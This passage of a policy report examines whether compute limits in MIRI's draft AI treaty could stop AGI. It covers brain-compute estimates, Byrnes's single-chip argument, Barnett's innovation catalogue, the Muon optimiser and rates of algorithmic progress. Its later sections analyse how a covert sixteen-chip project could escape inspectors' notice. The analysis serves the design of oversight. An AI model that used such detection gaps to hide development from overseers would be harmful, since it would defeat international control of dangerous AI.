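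Carlsmith applied the same method to the visual cortex. A good image classifier needs about 10^10 FLOP per second to recognise ten images a second, which is roughly the rate a person can manage. He then had to make two guesses, which he calls "very made-up", about how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to become as good as a person.

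The two remaining methods use physical limits and communication. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so even a perfect computer could perform only about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations per second on 20 watts. The brain need not compute by ordinary arithmetic, so this is not a strict ceiling for it. The communication method compares how fast information moves around a brain and around a computer. Carlsmith reports two such estimates but did not check them.

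| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second for a whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, Moravec's figure | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, compared with one 2017 Nvidia chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit at 20 watts | Up to 7 × 10^21 |

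Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 per cent. A single H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so by his estimate it could probably match the brain, but nobody knows how to write the software.

The estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows which biological details matter. Neuroscientists cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, so they cannot check whether a one-operation model of a spike is good enough. Simulating a whole brain with neural networks that each imitate one neuron in fine detail might take 10^21 FLOP per second. But neurons are noisy and redundant, so modelling every one of them may be unnecessary. Each estimate multiplies several such guesses, and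 tenfold errors in the same direction in two of them change the result a hundredfold.

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computing power would not establish the minimum needed for general intelligence. Carlsmith compares his task to counting the bricks in the only bridge one has ever seen. That many bricks are enough, but a better engineer might use fewer. The brain had to fit into a skull, run on the energy the body could supply, and evolve from existing structures. Carlsmith therefore finds the arguments for lower figures more convincing than those for higher ones, though he stresses that he is not a neuroscientist and that the science is far from settled.

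### The lifetime calculation

A computer that matches a brain's speed can run a finished system, but training one takes far more computation because the system has to run over and over while it learns. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for instance, played about 5 million games of Go against itself while training.

People also need training, and their upbringing offers a rough measure of how much. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure:

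```
10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP
```

By coincidence, that is also the ceiling on training in MIRI's draft agreement, which the drafters based on existing language models. Counting twenty years instead of thirty would lower the total by only a third. The brain figure matters much more:

| Brain's speed, FLOP per second | Thirty years of learning | Position under MIRI's draft | Sixteen H100s | One H100 |
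|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 FLOP | Approval begins here | 18 days | 10 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling on all training | 5 years | 80 years |
| 10^17 | 10^26 FLOP | 100 times the ceiling | 500 years | 8,000 years |

The times are for chips running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. If the low figure is right, a group with sixteen unmonitored chips could train about twenty systems a year, each for the equivalent of a human lifetime. If the central figure is right, it could finish one attempt in five years, so it would have almost no chance to correct mistakes. If the high figure is right, the limit on chips would restrict brain-like AI about as well as it restricts large language models. All three figures lie within the range that Carlsmith considers plausible, so a treaty body cannot determine from current neuroscience which of these situations it is in.

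The calculation also assumes, generously, that the machine learns as much from each second of experience as a child does, and that somebody has already found a design as good as the one a child is born with. Today's methods fall well short. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or twenty lifetimes at the central figure, and GPT-4 could not do most of the jobs that an adult can learn. Either current methods waste most of their computation compared with a brain, or the central figure is too low, and the lifetime calculation cannot show which.

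A graphics chip that matches the brain on paper might run a brain-like program much more slowly than the brain does. Graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, as a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected. A faithful model of the brain performs scattered operations on a small part of a very large memory, because most synapses are quiet at any moment. Researchers could perhaps redesign the program to suit the chip, but nobody knows how well that would work because the algorithm hasn't been discovered.

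### Byrnes's case for one gaming chip

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AGI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks the requirement is lower still. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new kind of AI will match a person's ability and speed on something like one consumer graphics card, and that such a card could also train it from scratch. He considers such a system extremely dangerous and hopes researchers don't find it until somebody knows how to make it safe.

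Byrnes's argument starts with the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It contains about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Byrnes believes that the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak, move or reason depending on its input. If he is right, somebody who understood one patch of cortex would understand most of what makes people intelligent. The Thousand Brains Project builds on a similar idea.

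Byrnes also makes an argument that does not require the cortex to be so uniform. The plan for the entire brain has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change that plan after the human and chimpanzee lineages split. Yet people with brains built from that one plan invented farming, science and rockets, none of which the brain evolved to do. The plan for a general intelligence must therefore be fairly compact.

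He then argues that the method remains undiscovered. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortical layers do, and simulations based on them are only toy models. A correct and complete theory would give a simulation that could do whatever a real cortex does together with a few other parts of the brain, and nobody has one.

The argument that general intelligence could need only a single chip is based on estimates of how much computation the brain does. Learning algorithms differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of computation, as researchers saw when transformers overtook LSTMs, an older kind of network. Byrnes concludes that the performance curves of language models can't be used to judge a method as different as the brain's. He considers the brain itself a better guide, and puts its computation at the low end of the range of estimates. He expects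 a brain-like method to need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022.

Byrnes's figures are consistent with each other, but only if nearly everything goes well. He uses GPT-4 as his example, and a thousandth of its training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Spread over a thirty-year lifetime, that is about 2 × 10^13 FLOP per second, close to the bottom of Carlsmith's main range. The gaming card in Byrnes's earlier work, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second and would take more than seven years to do that much computation. Using less precise numbers can make it up to about ten times faster, cutting the time to about eight months at best. Byrnes says that one card might take "many months" and expects researchers to use something more like ten H100s. Those would need about two months at 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, or a little over three weeks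 on MIRI's more optimistic assumptions.

The evidence for these claims is weaker than their confident tone suggests. Byrnes does not defend the estimate in the essay and refers readers to an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he gave a 75 per cent probability that one high-end gaming card would be enough to run an AGI. But he was writing about running the system after people had already spent a few years making the method more efficient. Training the first version from scratch is more demanding.

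If Byrnes is right anyway, a group could complete the whole training run on hardware that nobody was tracking. He thinks that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups worldwide could use it, and that knowing the location of every large data centre would help only slightly.

### Would the first version need so little?

The lifetime calculation leaves out evolution, although a newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection. A commenter on Byrnes's essay asked why the right measure should be one lifetime rather than something closer to evolution's total computation. Another replied that evolution searches so inefficiently that its total deserves less weight, though still some.

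The human genome has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and it describes the whole body, so it cannot specify the strengths of the brain's 10^14 or more synapses. Evolution could have supplied the learning method, some drives and reflexes, and a rough layout, but a child has to learn most of the rest. Anyone who had the design could therefore train a copy without repeating evolution's search. Whoever first looks for the design would still have to search, but researchers have advantages that evolution lacked, such as being able to examine a working brain and think about it.

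A more serious objection is that new technologies rarely start out at their most efficient. The longest reply to the essay predicts that the first working version would be roughly a thousand times less efficient than the brain, so somebody would train it on a big cluster well before anyone could do so on a gaming card. Training it would take about 10^27 FLOP using Carlsmith's central figure, and 2 × 10^25 using Byrnes's much lower one, which would still take sixteen H100s a century.

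Byrnes answers that researchers will make the easy savings in compute early, while the method still looks unimpressive. He doubts that anybody would run a year-long training when a few months of work could make it much shorter. His argument is reasonable for easy savings, but it gives no reason to think that they add up to a factor of a thousand.

Without a treaty, developers can make up for a wasteful method by using more chips, so a wasteful version of general intelligence would probably come first, and everyone would see it. If a treaty banned large clusters, a team working in secret would have to develop an efficient version without first building a wasteful one. Chip limits should therefore delay general intelligence, perhaps by a long time, but the version that eventually appeared would be the hardest for inspectors to find.

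Another commenter doubts that a much better algorithm exists. Researchers have designed several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which roughly match it but don't clearly beat it. If such different designs perform about equally well, they may share a bottleneck, and most of the gains may come from scale. The commenter also cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets, which would mean that the discovery Byrnes expects has largely been made.

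The comparison between architectures is good evidence that the next variation on the transformer won't bring a huge reduction in compute. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes's view, because these architectures all learn in much the same way, adjusting their weights in small steps to predict the next word in a large body of human text. If this way of learning is the bottleneck, comparing architectures would not reveal it. Millidge's view is harder to dismiss. If he is right that the cortex and the transformer already do similar things, people must learn faster for some other reason, perhaps because of the older parts of the brain or the way people gather their own experience.

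### Will anyone find it soon?

None of these replies shows that low-compute general intelligence is physically impossible. The human brain runs on 20 watts, and a modest number of chips could match the more plausible estimates of its computation. But most of the evidence about the brain's speed doesn't help predict whether somebody will discover how to build general intelligence with so few chips in the next decade.

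People have studied the cortex for generations and spent billions of dollars on it without finding its algorithm, which one commenter called a reason for relief. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies could rarely have been discovered many years earlier than they were, but he replies that some ideas take a long time to find even though they are simple in hindsight. The mathematics of cause and effect confused people for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave it a clear framework. Nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, but it may have an elegant proof.

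These examples show that a simple answer can go undiscovered for a very long time. The Riemann hypothesis was posed in 1859 and is still unproven.

Cheaper computing is a better reason to expect faster progress. One commenter estimated that a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, his rough figure for a human lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. If the advantages of brain-like learning appear only at that scale, few academic researchers could have tested it before now, and their past failures are weak evidence about the future. He still thought that cheaper computing and the growth in AI research would not by themselves justify much more than a 25 per cent chance of AGI within ten years.

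This argument only partly works for Byrnes. At the same prices, his figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would have cost about $13,000. A laboratory could have afforded that some years earlier, so a shortage of chips would not explain why nobody has succeeded. The less computing power AGI needs, the more the failure to build it so far suggests that the missing idea is hard to find.

The number of missing ideas also matters. Evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so another commenter suggested that the brain's method might combine about twenty separate innovations, which would fit easily in a genome. Researchers might need years to find each one. Even a simple core can take that long, since someone could explain the essentials of a modern language model in thirty pages, but the field needed many years to work them out. A further reply compared the brain to a steam engine, which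 engineers developed through a series of cruder machines that all worked. Someone copying a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Researchers who copy the brain could be in that position, and then observers could infer little from their lack of results about how close they were.

Byrnes says "probably 5 to 25 years" and adds that nobody really knows. He avoids discussing how the new method might work in case this helps somebody build it. That is responsible if he is right, but it leaves outsiders with little of his reasoning to assess.

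#### Language models might get there first

The dispute may never matter if large language models reach AGI before anybody understands the cortex. Byrnes is sure that they will not reach superintelligence, however much training or software is added, but he does not argue the point in his essay. In an interview in early 2026, he said that language models learn from tens of thousands of lifetimes' worth of text and get most of their ability from imitating it, whereas people invented mathematics with nobody to imitate. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for thousands of years with no new data, would build up new fields of knowledge as humanity did, because what they work out does not become a lasting part of the network.

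In the same interview he admitted that, if forced to guess, he would have expected language models to be less capable than they had become. They have improved a lot since then, including on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. This progress should reduce confidence in any firm distinction between what language models can work out and what they can only imitate, though it doesn't refute Byrnes, who is talking about knowledge that accumulates over months and years.

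A language model might also discover the new method itself. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, much like search engines and programming libraries, but does not think they will make the discovery. If he is wrong, a treaty that stopped the models from growing could slow the search, though existing models could continue it.

#### Alexander's estimate from past breakthroughs

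Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, tries to forecast the next paradigm without knowing what it will be. The blogger is arguing against people who say that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. He dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years will probably last about n more. A common version of the rule reproduces his numbers:

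```
chance of a new paradigm within t years = t / (t + n)

as big as the transformer,     n = 9:   3 / (3 + 9)       = 25%
as big as deep learning,       n = 16:  5.3 / (5.3 + 16)  = 25%
```

By this formula, there is a 25 per cent chance of another shift as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five. Within ten years, the chances are 53 per cent for a shift as large as the transformer and 38 per cent for one as large as deep learning. Alexander thinks the wait could be shorter, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems may begin to contribute to the research.

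The rule is useful for answering people who assume that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it won't arrive in their lifetime. It can't support precise probabilities, because it depends on which breakthroughs one counts and has only one waiting time for each size of shift. It also predicts only that some new paradigm will arrive, and that paradigm might fall well short of AGI.

The larger limitation for a treaty is that Alexander's forecast concerns AI that would run on large clusters, not small hardware. Deep learning and the transformer both became important because they let developers turn more computation into better results, and he expects the next paradigm to do the same. The leading laboratories would adopt it when language models stopped improving, and would immediately run it on the clusters they already own. Limits on chips could prevent them from running it at that scale. His 25 per cent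 is therefore the chance that somebody finds a new way to build AI. The chance that it also leads to AGI on sixteen chips must be lower, but nobody has convincingly estimated how much lower.

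## How much AI progress comes from small experiments?

About half of the technical innovations behind two leading language models came from experiments that would fit on eight H100 chips. But the most valuable innovations helped large training runs far more than small ones, so limits on chips could prevent much of their benefit even after their discovery.

This evidence comes from language models, whose developers have published the most about where their methods came from. It shows how often small experiments have produced ideas that worked at scale, but not how much computation a new paradigm would need.

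### Barnett's catalogue of innovations

Peter Barnett, who helped write MIRI's draft agreement, wanted to know how much a limit on computing power would slow research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), he started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, because their developers had described their training in detail, and added the three earlier models they build on. He listed 36 innovations that the developers used in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

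For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the total number of operations and the combined speed of the chips. The total includes every model the researchers trained for the paper, even those trained only for comparison. For the transformer, he estimated 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight Nvidia P100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could repeat that work in under two hours.

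| Innovation | Purpose | Year | FLOP in the original paper | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Network design behind current language models | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 1.7 hours |
| Rotary position embedding | Tells the network where each word stands | 2021 | 1 × 10^20 | 4 hours |
| FlashAttention | Does the same calculation with less memory traffic | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 27 hours |
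| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against amount of data | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 | 6 months |
| Multi-head latent attention | Saves memory when the model runs | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several words ahead | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 years |

Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a cap. Either limiting total operations to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, around 10^21 FLOP, or limiting hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out about half of them. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, cites this result in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) and adds that he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

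MIRI's own thresholds would have stopped even less. In Barnett's table, 24 of the 36 innovations took less than 10^22 FLOP, and none took as much as 10^24. The thresholds also apply to single training runs, whereas these totals often cover several. Sixteen H100s could perform enough operations in a year for the experiments behind any one of the innovations except multi-token prediction. Memory might be a tighter limit, because some of the models would be hard to fit on sixteen chips.

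Six of the innovations clearly required more hardware than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, and one of those used the equivalent of about 480. But all six help developers spread training over many chips, so they would be of little use to a project with only sixteen.

### What the estimates leave out

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in successful papers. Researchers may have used much more compute on failures and early trials, and he suggests interviewing them to find out how much. His totals are therefore a lower bound on the compute they used, but the work may have required less, because researchers with fewer chips would probably have run smaller experiments and abandoned bad ideas sooner.

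He also left out later tests at larger scale and the earlier research behind each innovation. The catalogue doesn't cover unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or anything done after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

The hardware result is weaker than the one for operations. Barnett's table gives no chip speed for 13 of the 36 innovations, including ten of the twelve that used the most computation. If those ten also used the most chips, as seems likely, fewer than half of the 36 would have fit on eight H100s.

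The innovations that needed little compute also tend to be older. Excluding those that used almost none, the compute used to develop each innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware used would be about 1,000 H100s. A limit on chips would then slow research much more than it would have in the past.

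That forecast assumes new ideas need bigger experiments. Researchers may have already found most of the ideas that show up in small tests. But they may instead have run bigger experiments because their employers had bought more chips. If so, they would go back to small ones under a treaty. Barnett found that the two quantities rise together, which fits either explanation. He thinks strict caps could even push researchers towards methods that suit small systems.

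### Innovations that depend on scale

Barnett counted every innovation equally, but some matter far more than others. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each innovation contributed between 2012 and 2023.

They use a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and a new method needs C/f, then f is the gain. Earlier studies usually treated f as one number. Gundlach and colleagues let it vary with C:

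```
new method with C / f(C) operations  =  old method with C operations

compute-independent:  f(C) is about the same at every C
compute-dependent:    f(C) changes as C changes
```

The team trained small transformers and removed modern components one at a time to see how much more computation the models then needed. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, would give a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9. Even with published estimates for changes the team didn't test, such as better data, the total gain for small models was about 76. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the total gain over those years was 22,000.

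Most of the difference seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, the gap between them widened as the models improved. At a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation, and at a better one it needed 29 times less. The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023:

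```
LSTM to transformer                      352-fold
better balance of model size and data    3.7-fold
other innovations                        2.6-fold
all together                             about 3,360-fold
```

The two compute-dependent innovations, the transformer and the better balance, account for 88 per cent of this total on a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply.

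The figure of 352 is an extrapolation, because the largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters and nobody trained an LSTM at 10^22 FLOP for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that tuning LSTMs as carefully as the field has tuned transformers might also narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two curves by 25 per cent in each direction, the compute-dependent innovations still supplied most of the gain, so the general finding is more reliable than the exact multiplier.

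*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with different tests. Compute-independent innovations, including rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, gave gains of up to 3.5-fold on limited hardware, but the most valuable innovations were compute-dependent. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the research organisation Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. The technique looked unimportant in 2019 because researchers tested it mainly on small models that had memory to spare, but it became valuable once models grew.

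#### Finding an idea and benefiting from it

The transformer took little compute to discover, according to Barnett, and it is also the clearest case of an innovation that gains value with scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was already about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2017, so its inventors didn't need a large cluster to see that it worked. But developers needed far more chips to get most of the benefit.

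Other ideas are hard to find on a small scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published rules for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. The rules gave too little weight to data, partly because the team had used small models. The Chinchilla study corrected them two years later, using about 10^23 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might perform worse in small tests but better in large ones, so a researcher with few chips would discard them.

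Scher cites a 2025 interview with Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who build these models at Google, as evidence that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A secret team with a promising result on a few chips therefore couldn't be sure that it would hold at larger scale.

Inspectors could notice a team scaling up its idea. But if the idea is compute-independent, the team can benefit from it immediately on the chips it already has, without scaling up.

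However, "small" means something different in Gundlach's experiments than in MIRI's draft. The team's smallest gains come from models trained with about 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under two seconds. In about 24 days, the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale at which the transformer's estimated advantage is 352-fold. A team with sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore test an idea across a millionfold range of compute before needing a larger cluster. Limits on chips would still block ideas that help only above that range, but many ideas that count as compute-dependent would help within it.

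### The Muon optimiser

Muon is a recently invented optimiser, the rule that turns a network's errors into changes to its parameters. Within about a year, it went from hobby-sized experiments to training one of the largest open models.

Each layer of a network contains a table of parameters, W. After each batch of examples, the software calculates a second table, the gradient G, which shows how to change W to reduce the error. Simple optimisers take a small step of size η in that direction. The trouble is that a few patterns often dominate the gradient, so the network learns little from the rest. Muon gives all the patterns roughly equal strength. Leaving out some details, the steps are:

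```
the gradient, split into parts:   G = U S Vᵀ      (S holds the strength of each pattern)
simple step:                      W ← W − η G
Muon's step:                      W ← W − η U Vᵀ  (S left out)
```

Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few multiplications of tables.

In 2024, Keller Jordan and colleagues released Muon, software for training neural networks that grew out of public contests to train small networks as fast as possible. According to its page on PyPI, the site that distributes it, Muon cut the record time for learning to classify a standard set of small photographs from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100 chip, and improved the speed record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

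Jordan prefers such contests to papers as a test of optimisers. "I only trust speedruns", he wrote, as quoted by the blogger varunneal. A contest gives everyone the same target, and a new method can't easily win just by being compared with a badly tuned old one. But it couldn't show whether Muon would work on a model thousands of times larger.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tested that next. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), which appeared in February 2025, Jingyuan Liu and 27 colleagues report that Muon needed two changes. They added weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters slightly so that they don't grow too large, and they adjusted the size of the steps for different parts of the network. With these changes, Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW, the usual optimiser. The team used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, of which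 about 3 billion are active for any one word. They trained it on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard approximation gives the training compute:

```
6 × active parameters × tokens
Moonlight:  6 × (3 × 10^9) × (5.7 × 10^12)    ≈ 10^23 FLOP
Kimi K2:    6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP
```

Kimi K2 followed in July 2025. It has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time (Bai, Bao and colleagues, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Muon caused new problems at this size. Moonshot had to develop further techniques to keep the training stable, according to NVIDIA's model description, *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct* (2025).

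Later work suggests the gain is real but has limits. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two models, at up to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and its advantage grew when the models processed more examples at a time. Muon worked better, though, when AdamW still handled one type of layer. *Dion* (2025) calculates that for a model with 405 billion parameters, existing software would duplicate part of Muon's computation across many chips. *MuonAll* (2025) notes that when Moonshot used Muon to fine-tune another developer's finished model, the result only equalled AdamW's. A small group that wanted to improve a released model might therefore gain nothing from Muon.

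Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would have had two chances to notice Muon after the contests. Moonlight would have needed approval, and Kimi K2 would have used about three times the computation allowed for any training. But a secret team wouldn't have needed to train a model as large as Kimi K2 to benefit from Muon. If Muon also halves the computation for small models, sixteen chips could do the work of thirty-two as soon as the team started using it.

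Muon is a single published success, so it doesn't show how often similar ideas fail or stay secret. A twofold efficiency gain is also modest, since the field makes that much progress in under eight months at the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

AI systems can now take part in this kind of research. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had coding agents work on a version of the contest in which competitors may change little besides the optimiser. Anthropic's Opus kept stopping, while OpenAI's Codex kept going but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings. Despite these flaws, the contest suits automation well because its experiments are short and its score is clear.

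### How fast do computing requirements fall?

The threefold annual rate comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They analysed hundreds of language models and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, which people usually round to three.

Other researchers think the true rate is lower. Models that use better methods also tend to use more computation, which makes it hard to separate the two effects. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could cut the estimated total gain by about a factor of ten. Their own reconstruction gives a gain of 2.1-fold a year, which still depends on developers using ever larger training runs. The roughly 76-fold gain for small models comes to only 1.5-fold a year if spread evenly over 2012 to 2023.

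Moonshot's latest model falls in the middle of this range. *Kimi K3* (2026) claims about 2.5 times the efficiency of Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. This is the developer's own figure, and it combines gains from changes to the network, the training method and the data.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms rather than data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined model designs and datasets from different years in small experiments. On what they call a naive reading of the results, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold, but call that estimate highly uncertain. If most of the progress does come from data, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms could miss its main source.

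#### Catching up with an existing model

In December 2025, a MIRI researcher proposed much higher rates, of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. These rates are for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed to match an earlier model's capabilities.

Catching up is likely to be faster than moving the frontier, because developers know that the goal is achievable and can train a small model on a larger one's answers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes a similar distinction between achieving existing abilities with less compute and achieving entirely new ones. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within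 seven months.

Catch-up rates can also exaggerate progress. A small model trained on a larger model's answers may do well on the tests used to compare them but worse on unfamiliar work. The small model also depends on the compute used to train the larger one, which isn't counted in the small model's training compute.

### How long would a threshold last?

These rates determine how long MIRI's thresholds would keep a given capability out of reach. If the computation it needs falls r-fold each year, the time for it to fall from C₀ to C₁ is:

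```
years = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(r)

from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP, at 3-fold a year:  ln(100) / ln(3) = 4.2 years
```

That lowers the compute needed for the capability from the ceiling on all training to the level at which nobody needs approval. A team with sixteen unmonitored H100s could attempt the training well before the requirement falls that far, because those chips perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

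| Reduction each year | Basis | Time to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | Time until sixteen H100s could train it within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, very small models | 11 years | 4 years |
| 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, growing models | 6.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 16-fold | Catch-up, low estimate | 1.7 years | 7 months |
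| 60-fold | Catch-up, high estimate | 1.1 years | 5 months |

Which row applies depends on whether the capability already exists. If a treaty took effect before anybody had built AGI, there would be no AGI to copy, so the catch-up rates would be a poor guide to when a small team could build it. They would be better for estimating how soon a small team could match the best models from when the treaty began. Those models could be dangerous themselves, or useful for further research.

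All these times assume that research continues as before, which a treaty would try to prevent. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls this speculative. If the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell in proportion to effort, progress that takes 4.2 years would take 42 with a tenth of the effort. The rate would probably fall by less, because the remaining researchers could work on the most promising ideas first and build on everything already published. AI systems could also replace some of the missing researchers.

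The calculation also assumes no sudden jumps in progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from ordinary language models to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run. If a secret project made a similar tenfold saving on the day a treaty took effect, the 4.2 years would fall to 2.1.

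## Why might a sudden gain from small-scale research go unnoticed?

A project on sixteen chips could go unnoticed because it does very little of the buying, building and hiring that make a large AI project hard to hide. Even inspectors who knew about it would struggle to judge how close it was to AGI, because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities from its chips and methods, and tests can miss some abilities. Researchers also disagree about how gradually a new kind of AI would improve. Weak versions might be useful for years before a strong one appeared, or the whole change might take a few months.

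### Signals of a project

A developer with 100,000 H100s has spent about $3 billion on chips at 2025 prices. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need about 70 megawatts. The developer has to arrange that supply with a power company, put up buildings and hire hundreds of people. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

| Signal | Project on 100,000 H100s | Project on sixteen H100s or fewer |
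|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Huge orders from very few suppliers | An order like those of many laboratories, or none if the team already owns the chips |
| Power use | About 70 megawatts for the chips | About 11 kilowatts for the chips |
| Spending | Billions of dollars | About $500,000, plus salaries |
| Hiring | Hundreds of specialists | A few people, perhaps from another field |
| Publications | Papers and technical reports that the whole field reads | A paper that looks like many others, or none |
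| Released models | Products that customers and outside testers can try | Perhaps nothing until the work is finished |

Even hiring, which might seem the most promising of these signals, could fail to reveal a small project. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could help advance frontier AI, and an intelligence service could watch a group of that size. But a small team would hire so few of them that it could go unnoticed. The paper on the Tiny Recursive Model, for example, has only one author, Jolicoeur-Martineau. A new paradigm might also come from people outside the group, such as neuroscientists.

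Publications are currently the best signal of low-compute research. Outsiders know about HRM, TRM and CompressARC because the researchers chose to publish their papers and code. A treaty that banned such work would remove much of this signal, since law-abiding researchers would stop the work and the others would have a reason to keep quiet. Scher expects some people to break the rules openly out of conviction, but they would be the easiest violators to find.

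A published paper also gives little warning if nobody recognizes its importance. Byrnes expects the method behind ASI to look like a niche subject until shortly before it succeeds. He compares it to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI that wins on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters, but that most of the field ignores.

The remaining signs of a small project come mainly from the people involved. Colleagues may talk, and researchers usually have to keep notes, code and records of experiments. These could be strong evidence once investigators had a reason to look at a particular team, but they would rarely provide that reason. Scher concludes that covert AI research looks harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because only its chips and data centres have a notable physical footprint and it needs few chips.

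### Predicting what a system can do

Even if inspectors found the team and could see exactly how many operations its chips had performed, they couldn't calculate what the resulting system could do. Developers of language models can predict fairly well how a larger training run will improve a model's average score at predicting text, but not which practical abilities the model will gain. With a new paradigm, they wouldn't even have past training runs to extrapolate from.

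The same trained model can also perform very differently depending on how people use it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of programs with a common memory flaw. Another group then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The model had no further training, so a record of its training compute would not have changed.

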